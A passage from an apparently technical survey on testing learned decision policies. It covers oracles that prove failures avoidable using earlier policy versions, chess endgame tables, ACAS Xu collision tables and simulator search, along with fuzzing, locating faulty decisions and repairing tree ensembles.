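| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Comparison without search worked well in Satellite and Transport but found almost nothing in the last two domains. The combination was the most reliable oracle overall. Its worst result was in Blocksworld, where it confirmed 34.7% of the states, compared with 69.2% for all the tested oracles together.

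The main advantage of sharing bounds is speed. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually found more bugs than a bound-sharing oracle with searches of up to 1,000 states, but it took more than half an hour to catch up. In Gripper, Satellite and VisitAll, the same bound-sharing oracle found more bugs in four hours than any competitor except the combination, partly because it tested more states.

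### Comparing a policy with its earlier versions

Training usually produces many intermediate versions of a policy, which developers can easily keep. Sievers and colleagues compare the final policy with these earlier versions. If any of them does better from a state, that state is a bug in the final policy. The researchers selected 20 of the 240 versions from one training process, choosing ones that had done well on separate validation problems. For each test state, the oracle runs at most five of the 20, starting with those that have exposed the most bugs per run so far.

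An earlier version of the policy can reveal a bug even if it never reaches the goal. Suppose the final policy reaches the goal from s at cost 18, passing through a state m at cost 12. An earlier version gets from s to m at cost 7, then loops without reaching the goal. Following the earlier version to m and the final policy from there costs 7 + 6 = 13, which is less than 18, so s is a bug. The more advanced oracle finds such combinations by storing bounds for every state that any run visits. It also starts some of the earlier versions from states partway along the final policy's run.

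Sievers and colleagues compared this oracle with the best combination from 2023, using up to 100 test states per problem and two hours of computing time. The table gives the percentage of states confirmed as bugs in four of their ten domains.

| Domain | Policy failed: earlier versions | Policy failed: 2023 combination | Policy failed: both | Goal reached: earlier versions | Goal reached: 2023 combination | Goal reached: both |
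|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 35.4 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 68.5 | 33.4 | 77.4 |
| Transport | 95.7 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 47.1 | 36.9 | 56.3 |
| Rovers | 44.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 29.3 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| Sokoban | 6.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 5.3 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

In Blocksworld, earlier versions of the policy exposed twice as many wasteful plans as the 2023 combination. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they exposed very little. The final policy solved only 7 of the 43 Sokoban problems from their initial states, and ten versions together solved 8. Versions from the same training process tend to fail on the same problems, and the oracle cannot detect a weakness they all share.

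### Robots that search simulated homes

The same kind of comparison can test whether a robot wastes effort. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, tested four neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a home to find an object. They ran each task twice, with one of four changes in the second run:

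- The robot first heads for a different object and then returns to its original task.
- The tester replaces one action halfway through the run.
- The robot's camera has a narrower field of view.
- The furniture has different materials, or the lighting changes.

None of these changes should make the shortest route shorter. In one test, a robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 in total when it had to head for an intermediate goal first, so the first route was far from optimal. Across the four networks, the second run was shorter in 20.3% of cases after a replaced action and in 33.6% to 37.0% after the other changes. The overall average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six alternative methods.

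A shorter second run proves that a shorter route existed, but the robot may have had no way to know about it. These robots have to search for the object, and even a perfect searcher sometimes looks in the wrong room first. Wu and colleagues attribute one case to a detour that let the robot see more of the home early on. If new lighting sent the robot on a different but equally good search, the second run would be shorter up to half the time. The 37.0% rate for changed scenes is therefore weak evidence of bad decisions, although a route with 254 unnecessary steps is worth investigating.

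Other relations describe only what a tester expects. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, ran 9,320 pairs of tests on robots that follow written instructions. One of their relations requires the robot to move in nearly the same way when the instruction says "grab the apple" instead of "pick the apple". The tester has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a robot that takes a different path may still do the job equally well. Language tasks have a similar problem. Terragni's group manually checked 937 reported violations by language models and found that only about 62% were real errors. A relation proved for the model, like the dominance function, produces no such false reports.

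### What remains undecided, and when comparison is the better choice

Comparing runs can never prove that a failure was unavoidable. Suppose a policy for the robot in the room always switches to the right lane in row 3. It crashes from both A and B, so comparing the runs doesn't show that the crash was avoidable, even though the left lane is free. The comparison would give the same result if crates blocked all of row 3. Only an oracle that can rule out every route can distinguish the two cases.

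Sievers and colleagues' results for Spanner, a domain where a worker can run out of tools, show how many failures this can leave unexplained. The policy failed from 611 of the test states that every oracle processed. Their strongest combination confirmed 4.9% of these failures as bugs. The remaining 580 or so may have been unavoidable or may be bugs the oracle missed, and a developer can't tell which from these results.

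Comparing runs is still the better choice when the tester has a simulator but no planning model, as in the three games, or when the problems are too large for a planner. It works best on a policy that usually succeeds, because each proof needs a successful run to compare with. It also suits a developer who wants many examples of mistakes quickly, perhaps to retrain the policy. If a planning model is available, the tester can compare runs first and use the slower planner only on the failures that remain unexplained. The tester needs a proof that those failures were dead ends before dropping them from a test suite as impossible.

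## Oracles without a planning language: solved tables and simulator search

A tester does not need to run a planner to prove that a failure was unavoidable if someone has already solved the problem and stored the result for every state. Chess endgames are the best-known example. Most problems are too large for this, but a simulator that can return to an earlier state still lets the tester try alternatives to the policy's actions.

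### Building a chess endgame table

An endgame table lists every legal arrangement of a few chess pieces, with either side to move, and gives the result under perfect play. A program computes it backwards from checkmate:

1. Mark every position in which Black is checkmated as a win for White.
2. Mark every position in which it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which it is Black's turn, Black has a legal move, and all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
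4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new position qualifies.

The program then does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. For Black, the positions that White can win are an unsafe region around the checkmates. The program finds this region the same way as Prop-U, the backward search for unsafe states, with White's moves in place of the unfavourable outcomes.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, and a promotion replaces a pawn with another piece, so the program needs the tables for those positions first. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, gives the order for eight-piece endgames, starting with those without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on. To solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs 175 eight-piece endgames. It would need only eight if it considered just promotions to a queen, but it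 would get some positions wrong.

Complete chess tables exist for up to seven pieces, which allow about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10^16. Lichess has published part of the eight-piece table, which takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of the positions. In each of these, a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither can promote before a capture, so play stays within this set until a capture leads to a position in the seven-piece tables. The same idea could help with other problems, because an exact table for one part of a problem can be computed without solving the rest if every way out of that part leads to a state whose value is known.

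### Mistakes by learned chess players

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns chess by playing against itself, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead along the most promising moves. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared the program's moves with solved endgame tables for three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions in which every move has the same result, since no move there can be a mistake.

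The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames, in which each side has a king and one other piece. The weak network had received only 60 training updates, and the search ran 400 simulations per move.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network | Weak network with search | Strong network | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
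| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the weak network chose a wrong move in 10% of these positions and the strong one in 0.23%. Search reduced the rates to 0.83% and 0.0035%. In three-piece positions, the strong network with search made no mistakes.

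In queen against rook, search corrected all the network's mistakes in positions where checkmate was only a few moves away. The network did worst at distances from checkmate for which few positions exist, probably because it had seen few of them in training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern for AlphaZero, tested on every legal tic-tac-toe position. AlphaZero played perfectly but often misjudged who was winning, mainly in positions it had rarely or never visited.

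Search occasionally made a choice worse. In one position described by Haque and colleagues, the network preferred a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations. Without the table, a tester using the 1,600-simulation search as an oracle would have counted the network's correct move as a mistake.

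Because a table covers every position, testers can also look for patterns in the mistakes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, examined endgames in which Black has only a king and a pawn. When White had a queen and a rook, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions misplayed by the neural network of Stockfish, another leading chess program, and in 57.5% of those it played correctly. A human player in these positions would usually just take the pawn.

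These error rates weight every position equally, but games reach some positions far more often than others. The 1.3% of eight-piece positions that Lichess has published include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. An error rate of 0.0035% over all positions may therefore differ greatly from the rate in real games.

Counting mistakes move by move can also miss a failure. If a player keeps choosing moves that preserve a win but never makes progress, every move passes the test, yet the game ends in a draw under chess's fifty-move rule. The same problem occurs in the two-state cycle, where a policy goes back and forth forever. Tables that store the distance to checkmate would make this failure detectable, but Haque and colleagues leave that to future work.

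### Tables for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows a comparable test outside games. Its designers divided encounters between two aircraft into a grid of distances, angles and speeds. They then computed the expected cost of each advisory using dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. The five advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system has five tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each.

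The tables take up several gigabytes, too much for typical avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to replace them. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it advised no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advised a turn. This difference would not be visible in a single average, because states that need no turn make up a large part of the table.

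The comparison counted any difference from the table's advisory, even if a weak left turn was almost as good as a strong one, so the differences in 30% to 43% of the states that need a turn were not necessarily all errors. The chess studies counted only moves that changed the result. A tester could use the costs in the tables to make a similar distinction here, by calculating how much worse the network's advisory was. This might explain how the networks could do well in simulation while disagreeing with the table so often.

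Agreement on single decisions also does not show whether the aircraft will collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each set of states, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They continued until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. They rounded the states to a grid to make the number of cases finite, and refined the grid until they found collisions that also occur without rounding.

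They found such collisions even with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight ahead. Their method follows only the networks' own advisories, so it does not check whether another policy would have avoided the collision, though that seems very likely. Even two aircraft approaching head-on at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second each take about 25 seconds to cover the 60,760 feet between them, which leaves time to turn by up to 75 degrees.

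A complete table can also correct the policy during use. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared networks with the table at every grid point of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. The best designs matched the table on at least 97% of the points. They stored the correct advisory for each remaining point in a small extra table, which the aircraft would consult before the network. The combination is correct at every grid point, but the check does not cover states between the points.

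Boniol and colleagues instead compressed the original tables into binary decision diagrams without changing any advisory. If the compressed tables fit on the aircraft, there is little reason to use a learned policy. A table is therefore most useful for testing when it is too large to deploy or when, as in chess, the learned policy must also handle states that no table covers.

### Backtracking in a simulator

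Most video games and robots have no complete table, but a tester can often run a simulator. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to find a successful run and the dangerous moments along it. They tested neural networks that play Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs to the right and jumps over pits and enemies.

Their program searches depth-first. Suppose the character is running towards a pit and the search first tries to keep running. The character goes over the edge, and every action tried in mid-air ends in a fall. The search backs up to the state before the edge and tries a jump. If the jump works, the search continues to the right until it reaches the end of the level. The actions that led there, without the abandoned attempts, form the reference run. The state before the edge is a boundary state, meaning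 success is still possible but one of the actions can lead to a state from which failure is certain.

Tappler and colleagues call a state bad only if every policy fails from it with probability 1, so "certain" has a different meaning here than in worst-case safety. A moving truck whose brakes sometimes fail is unsafe in the worst-case sense, but it is not in a bad state if it is far from the end of the line.

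To test a policy, the program replays the reference run up to a boundary state and lets the policy take over for 40 steps. It repeats each test ten times because the outcome can vary. The policy with the most actions to choose from lost a life in about 38% of these tests, and a policy that could only run fast and jump to the right did so in 10%. The policies did best at the early boundary states, which they had practised most. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

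Each of these tests starts on the reference run, and the rest of that run succeeds from there, so a failure is avoidable, at least if the simulator repeats the run reliably. A second type of test puts the policy in more varied situations by trying every combination of actions just before a boundary state. Some combinations may leave the character over a pit with no way back, so a failure there is weaker evidence against the policy.

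Random outcomes also limit what the search can show. If the least likely outcome of an action has probability p, the program tries the action

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times to have a probability c of seeing that outcome. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 tries. But this guarantee covers only one outcome of one action. If a run depends on ten actions that each have such a rare outcome, the probability of seeing all ten outcomes is only about 35%. The search may therefore treat a state as hopeless because it never saw the outcome that would have saved the character.

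In games where the character can return to an earlier state, the search could also misclassify harmless states as bad. It does not revisit states, so it treats a detour that leads back to an earlier state the same as one that ends in a fall. This hardly matters in the Mario experiment, because the search only moved the character to the right.

The researchers also compared the policies' scores with those of action sequences they generated by starting from the reference run and repeatedly altering and recombining sequences, keeping those that scored well or reached new states. Among the policies trained longest, only the one with the fewest actions initially scored higher than these sequences. The comparison relies on the same principle as plan-improvement tools such as Aras. Developers can also use successful runs as demonstrations for retraining.

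### Blaming the agent or the environment

AIProbe, the tool from *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, applies simulator search to many environments. It varies properties such as grid size and obstacle position, sampling evenly across the range of each one. It picks a start and a goal, then runs both the agent and its own search. If the search finds a safe path to the goal and the agent does not, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the search finds no safe path, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

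The search first estimates the distance to the goal by dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals and counting the intervals between start and goal. If the estimate is 124, for example, it tries random sequences of 124 actions in the simulator. It then makes a new estimate from the states where those sequences end and continues, up to a fixed depth. When it enters a forbidden state, it backs up one step.

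The researchers generated 10,000 tasks for each environment and repeated this with different random seeds. In a version of ACAS Xu, AIProbe attributed an average of 263 failures to the agent and 25 to the environment. In another environment, three agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding. AIProbe attributed 98 failures to the agents at first, and 4,688 after the researchers retrained them without information about each other's positions. This suggests that the test can detect serious defects in an agent.

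A successful search is good evidence against the agent because it provides a sequence of actions that works. But a search that finds nothing within a depth limit does not prove that the task is impossible. Suppose an agent has three actions to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions leads safely across a field of lava. A random sequence has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of being correct. Backing up after mistakes improves these odds, but a limited search can still stop before it finds the way across.

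The researchers compared this search with breadth-first search, which tries all single actions, then all sequences of two, and so on. Breadth-first search reports a task as impossible only when no new states are left to explore. Both searches had 30 minutes per task.

| Environment | Search | Solved | Judged impossible | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
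| ACAS Xu | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Three agents | Breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
| Three agents | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| Flappy Bird | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Lava | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Lava | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe classified 817 tasks as impossible, but breadth-first search proved this for only 20. AIProbe is meant to confirm that a task is impossible with its own breadth-first search. That search is very unlikely to have finished for most of the 817 tasks, because the same method rarely finished within the same time limit. Many of the tasks may be impossible, but the search has not proved it.

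The lava verdicts are much more reliable because breadth-first search can cover every state. The grids have at most 50 × 50 cells and the agent can face in four directions, so there are at most 10,000 states.

More computing time does not help if the network guides the search toward the wrong moves. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced win after exploring more than a million positions, because its network rated another move higher and steered the search away from the win. A conventional chess program would typically find the win almost at once.

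When the search finds no solution, it would be sounder to blame the environment only if the search covered every reachable state, and otherwise to leave the failure undecided. AIProbe already leaves the failure undecided when it runs out of time, but not when it reaches its depth limit. Blaming the environment too early can hide a defect in the agent, because a developer who believes the task is impossible will change the environment or drop the test. Dead-end detectors could settle some of the undecided cases, but they need a description of the actions, and a simulator provides only the actions' results.

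AIProbe also needs a simulator that repeats runs exactly. The researchers did not assign blame in a two-legged walking task, because small rounding errors in its physics engine made the same actions lead to different results.

### Deciding whether a car crash was avoidable

Driving tests could use a search like AIProbe's to check whether a failure was avoidable, but most use simpler rules or don't check. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most studies recorded a failure without considering whether the car could have avoided it. It names two exceptions. One searches for situations that lead to either a near miss or a collision that is only just unavoidable. The other uses controller synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller that meets a requirement. Constructing a controller that avoids the collision proves that the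 collision was avoidable.

Later studies have used various rules to decide whether a collision was avoidable:

- *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) asks whether a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it. This standard comes from an international regulation on automated lane keeping.
- *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) calls a collision avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, which cover three seconds.
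- *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls it avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare.
- *ReactBench-AD* (2026) calls it unavoidable if braking along the car's recorded path, at any constant rate up to 8 m/s², would not have prevented it.

The same crash can get different verdicts under these rules. Suppose a test begins with a car driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 28 metres away. There is no room to swerve, and the car never brakes. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it after 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the crash would not count as unavoidable under *ReactBench-AD*. Under the rule from *Teach-to-Crash*, the car would need 20²/13 + 1.5 ≈ 32 metres, so the crash would not count as avoidable. A human driver who took one second to react would have only 8 metres left to brake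 and would also crash.

None of these rules is an exact oracle. A car that can't brake in time may still be able to swerve, so the braking rule may classify an avoidable collision as unavoidable. Conversely, 5 metres of free space to the side is little help half a second before a crash, because even with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the car would move only one metre in that time. The sensor rule tests whether the car could have known about the danger, which a search with complete information does not test.

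The choice of rule matters more in some tests than in others. *ReactBench-AD* measures how driving models react to objects inserted into their path. When the hazard was half a second away, 22% of all test cases in one dataset and 28% in the other met the benchmark's definition of unavoidable, but none did with more time. Leaving these cases out changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points.

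*Teach-to-Crash* uses a language model to generate crashes for testing. The share of collisions it counted as avoidable ranged from about 40% for a simulator's standard autopilot to 84% for a learned driver in the same setup. The paper describes its rule for avoidability as a proxy for how useful a failure may be for analysis. A rough rule is acceptable for that purpose, but the rates do not measure how many crashes a better driver would have avoided.

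### Trying other actions from the same robot state

A robot simulator lets testers compare actions directly by restoring the same state and trying each one. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, did this with a learned policy that performs household tasks in simulated kitchens. The policy proposes a sequence of actions and an image of the expected result. Because its proposals are partly random, it can produce many different proposals from the same state.

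The researchers recorded 48 states from four tasks and generated 16 proposals for each state. For each proposal, they restored the state, executed the proposal's first 16 actions, and let the usual policy finish the task. A random proposal led to success in 68.9% of cases. Always picking the best of the 16, which requires knowing the outcomes in advance, would have raised the rate to 79.2%.

These percentages imply that all 16 attempts succeeded from 32 states and all failed from ten. From the remaining six states, all in two of the tasks, only 17 of 96 attempts succeeded. A successful attempt proves that the task was still solvable, so the failures from these six states were avoidable. But it doesn't prove that the first 16 actions of a failed attempt were a mistake. The policy may have made its mistake later, or the successful attempt may have been lucky in how it continued.

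The ten states without a success remain undecided, for the same reason as AIProbe's unsolved tasks. The policy under test made all 16 proposals and completed every attempt, so its weaknesses affected all of them. A different policy, or a search over individual movements, might have succeeded.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated whole tasks from the beginning, with 16 runs in each of 720 scenes. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% after one run to 77.4% after all 16. It rose from 70% to 100% for turning off a tap but stayed at 63.3% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, where 11 of the 30 scenes had no successful run. A tester would have to check those 11 scenes another way before calling them impossible.

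The simulator was necessary for these comparisons because the policy's own predictions were a poor guide to the results. In a separate test on 24 tasks, the researchers chose among four proposals using various scores, which were based on either the predicted images or the policy's own estimate of success. The best scoring method reached 66.8%, compared with 65.9% when the policy made only one proposal, a difference within the range of chance.

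Comparing actions in this way depends on restoring the state exactly. If a restart moved a cup slightly, the tester might credit an action with a success that was due to the cup's new position. Yuan and colleagues checked that the restored states matched and that replaying the first proposal's 16 actions gave the same result. They also reproduced one complete attempt four times, but did not try to reproduce the others. Exact restoration is harder outside a simulator, whether for a physical robot or for software that has already sent data to other systems.

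## Finding failing runs, locating the wrong decision and repairing the policy

An oracle can evaluate only the states it is given, and a policy worth testing does well in most states. Testing therefore starts with fuzzing, an automatic search for runs that go badly. The oracle then locates the wrong decision in such a run, the developer repairs the policy, and the search starts again.

### Random walks towards poor performance

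In deterministic planning problems, a fuzzer looks for states from which the policy does badly. Steinmetz and colleagues use random walks from the problem's initial state. At each step, they run the policy from every possible next state, and the walk is more likely to move to states where the policy's plan has a higher cost. An optional filter drops states that are not novel enough. Walks guided by high cost, novelty or both did better than unguided ones.

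High cost is only a rough sign of a mistake, because some states are simply far from the goal. In 2024, Eisenhut and colleagues tried three biases that measure the shape of the policy's run instead:

- The detour bias looks for a stretch of the run that costs much more than the direct route. If the policy spends 12 between two states and a planning heuristic estimates that 4 would do, the detour is 8.
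- The loopiness bias looks for an expensive stretch that ends close to where it began, since a run that nearly closes a loop may soon repeat itself forever.
- The surface bias looks for an expensive stretch that brings the policy hardly any closer to the goal.

For each bias, they used walks of at most five steps to collect up to 100 test states per problem, then checked those states with the best oracle from 2023. The table gives the percentage of test states confirmed as bugs for ASNet policies in seven of the 12 domains.

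| Domain | No bias | Policy cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Woodworking | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| Scanalyzer | 42.4 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| Satellite | 67.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 85.9 |
| Blocksworld | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Floortile | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

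At least one of the new biases beat both older options in eight of the 12 domains and, with another type of network, in four of six. The gain over policy cost was often small.

A fuzzer that looks for failures works best where most failures are avoidable. In Floortile and MatchingBlocksworld, the 2022 tests showed that most failures are unavoidable, and unguided walks found the most bugs. A guided walk moves to a next state from which the policy fails whenever it finds one, so the guided walks probably collected many states where failure was unavoidable.

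Eisenhut and colleagues also replaced the estimated distances with exact ones where they could compute them. With exact distances, a positive detour value proves that a solvable state is a bug. The change raised the detour bias's share of confirmed bugs from 62.8% to 89.3% on the Scanalyzer states used for that comparison, but made little difference in many other domains. The researchers doubt that further biases would achieve much more.

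### Steering chance towards a failure

If actions can have several outcomes, a fuzzer can also choose which outcome occurs. The fuzzer of Jain and colleagues starts from a random initial state and follows the policy's actions, but it selects outcomes that bring the run closer to a failed state. It measures closeness by how far the state's variables are from meeting the failure condition.

Suppose the truck from the earlier examples is at position 10 with speed 5, its brakes can fail, and the policy brakes. If the brakes work, the truck moves to 14, and if they fail, it moves to 15. Reaching 21 counts as a failure, so the distances to failure are 7 and 6. A greedy fuzzer always chooses the brake failure. A sampling fuzzer gives each outcome a weight of e^(−distance), so it chooses the brake failure 73% of the time. If several outcomes are equally close, the fuzzer can look further ahead until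 one state is closest or it finds a failure.

Jain and colleagues ran five versions of the fuzzer 1,000 times on each problem. Guided versions found many more failing runs than choosing outcomes at random did. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took by far the longest. The exceptions were Blocksworld, where no version found a failure, and the control tasks, where every action has only one outcome, so there is nothing to choose.

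Like the adversaries in failure-seeking tests, this fuzzer may find many runs that fail only because of bad luck, so the oracle has to check them afterwards.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) needs neither a planning model nor access to the policy's internals. It keeps a pool of starting states and repeatedly makes a small change to one of them. It is more likely to pick states where a small change has a large effect on the policy's total reward. The changed state joins the pool if the policy gets less reward from it than from the original, or if the resulting run appears new. To measure novelty, MDPFuzz fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the states from earlier runs.

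The 2022 evaluation credited the novelty measure with finding more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious errors in the original code. In one test problem, for example, the pool stored the states where runs ended instead of the states where they started. The replication team reimplemented the method from scratch and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven problems.

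On every problem, the fuzzer found at least as many failures without the novelty measure as with it, including 175% more on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 33% more in a driving simulator. Computing novelty also more than doubled the running time on all problems except the driving simulator. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven problems. The exception was a lunar lander, where guidance would have been most useful because only about 0.5% of starting states led to failure.

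We cannot rank the fuzzers from these experiments, because Eisenhut and colleagues counted confirmed bugs, whereas the other two groups counted all failures, avoidable or not. Guidance by poor results or closeness to failure usually helped in all three studies. Guidance by novelty helped in the planning problems but not in MDPFuzz.

### Walking back from the failure

Once a fuzzer has found a failing run, fault analysis looks for the decision that took the run out of the safe region. Jain and colleagues work backward from the end of the run, use the oracle to check whether each state is safe, and store every result for use at earlier states.

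Take again the truck with perfect brakes that starts at position 0 with speed 5 and never changes its speed. It passes positions 5, 10, 15 and 20 and then runs off the line:

1. At position 20, even braking takes the truck to 24, so the state is unsafe.
2. At position 15, keeping the speed leads to position 20, which the oracle has already found to be unsafe. It only has to check braking and accelerating, and both fail too.
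3. At position 10, braking stops the truck just in time, so the state is safe. Keeping the speed there was the fault.

In a deterministic model, a run contains at most one fault, so the analysis can stop once it finds one. If actions can have several outcomes, the analysis has to continue back to the start of the run. It also has to check outcomes that did not occur, because a decision is a fault if any of its possible outcomes is unsafe.

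Jain and colleagues' fastest method, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A developer therefore usually has a single decision to examine, however long the run was. The other 14% may also contain faults, because the search may have run out of time or memory before finding them. Schmalz and Jain's iPI algorithm could replace TarjanSafe here and avoid its exponential worst case.

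### Alternatives limited to r departures

A fault shows where the policy lost the guarantee of safety, but not how much of its behaviour has to change. To measure this, Jain and colleagues limit the search to policies that depart from the tested policy at most r times in any run. A state is r-safe if at least one of these policies is certain to avoid failure from it. The search assigns a penalty of 1 to each departure and r + 1 to a failure, so a state is r-safe exactly when the lowest worst-case total penalty is at most r.

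Suppose a policy brakes correctly everywhere except at position 10 with speed 5, where it keeps its speed. One departure from the policy is enough, because the policy brakes from then on. Jain and colleagues describe this as fixing the policy by changing a single decision. The policy that never changes its speed needs five departures from the same state, one for each unit of speed. The number of departures therefore distinguishes an isolated mistake from a failure to learn braking at all, even though both policies have the same fault.

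The number of departures can differ from the number of decisions that need changing. If brakes can fail any number of times, the only safe choice for a parked truck is to stay parked. A policy that always sets off would need the same correction at every step, so no finite r is enough, even though only one decision is wrong. Conversely, one departure per run can require several changes to the policy, because different outcomes may need different corrections. Jain and colleagues considered counting changes over the whole policy, but found that this required too much computation.

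The limited search was no faster than the unlimited search on single states, but it was sometimes much faster on whole runs because it had fewer alternatives to rule out. However, a state may still be safe even if no single departure from the policy can avoid failure, so a fault found this way shows only where an easy correction stopped being possible.

### Repairing a tree ensemble

After locating a wrong decision, a developer has to change it without disturbing the rest of the policy. This is difficult in a neural network, where every weight may affect many decisions. Cascioli and colleagues therefore work with tree ensembles. Each decision tree tests a series of conditions on the state, such as whether the speed is below 4, and ends at a leaf that holds a value for every action. The ensemble sums each action's values across the trees and chooses the action with the highest total.

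Suppose an ensemble has two trees, and the truck's state at the fault leads to these leaves:

| | Brake | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf in tree 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Leaf in tree 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The policy keeps its speed. If the developer lowers the 3.0 in tree 1 to 2.4, the total for keeping the speed falls to 2.9, and the policy brakes. The change also affects every other state that leads to the same leaf, perhaps including position 9 at speed 5. This can correct similar mistakes that no test has found, but it can also make good decisions worse.

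When there are thousands of faults, a computer has to find leaf values that correct all of them at once. Cascioli and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It minimises the sum of all changes to the leaf values while requiring that, in each faulty state, some other action gets a higher total than the faulty one. Yes-or-no variables record which action that is.

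If two faulty states lead to the same leaf in every tree, the ensemble chooses the same action in both. No set of values can then correct both states if braking is wrong in one, keeping the speed is wrong in the other, and there is no third action. In that case, the program adds a tree that separates the two states and tries again.

The repair guarantees only that the policy chooses a different action, which may also be a fault. A later round of testing may find that fault, and the next repair must then avoid both actions. Cascioli and colleagues prove that, with unlimited time and memory, this loop of testing and repair ends with a safe policy if the model is finite and a safe policy exists.

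### How much safer the repaired policies were

The researchers trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate neural networks from the earlier safety tests. They looked for faults in runs from up to 10,000 starting states. For most problems, they then evaluated the repaired policy from 10,000 different starting states. In five smaller instances of the main comparison, they used every starting state for both purposes.

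For comparison, they also corrected the same faults with penalty trees. Each penalty tree makes one action unattractive in only one state.

The table shows nine of the 21 instances in the main comparison. An unsafe start is a starting state from which the policy can fail. Numbers in brackets distinguish instances of the truck problem, and CI and CA label the two versions of Blocksworld. Beluga is a logistics problem based on aircraft manufacturing.

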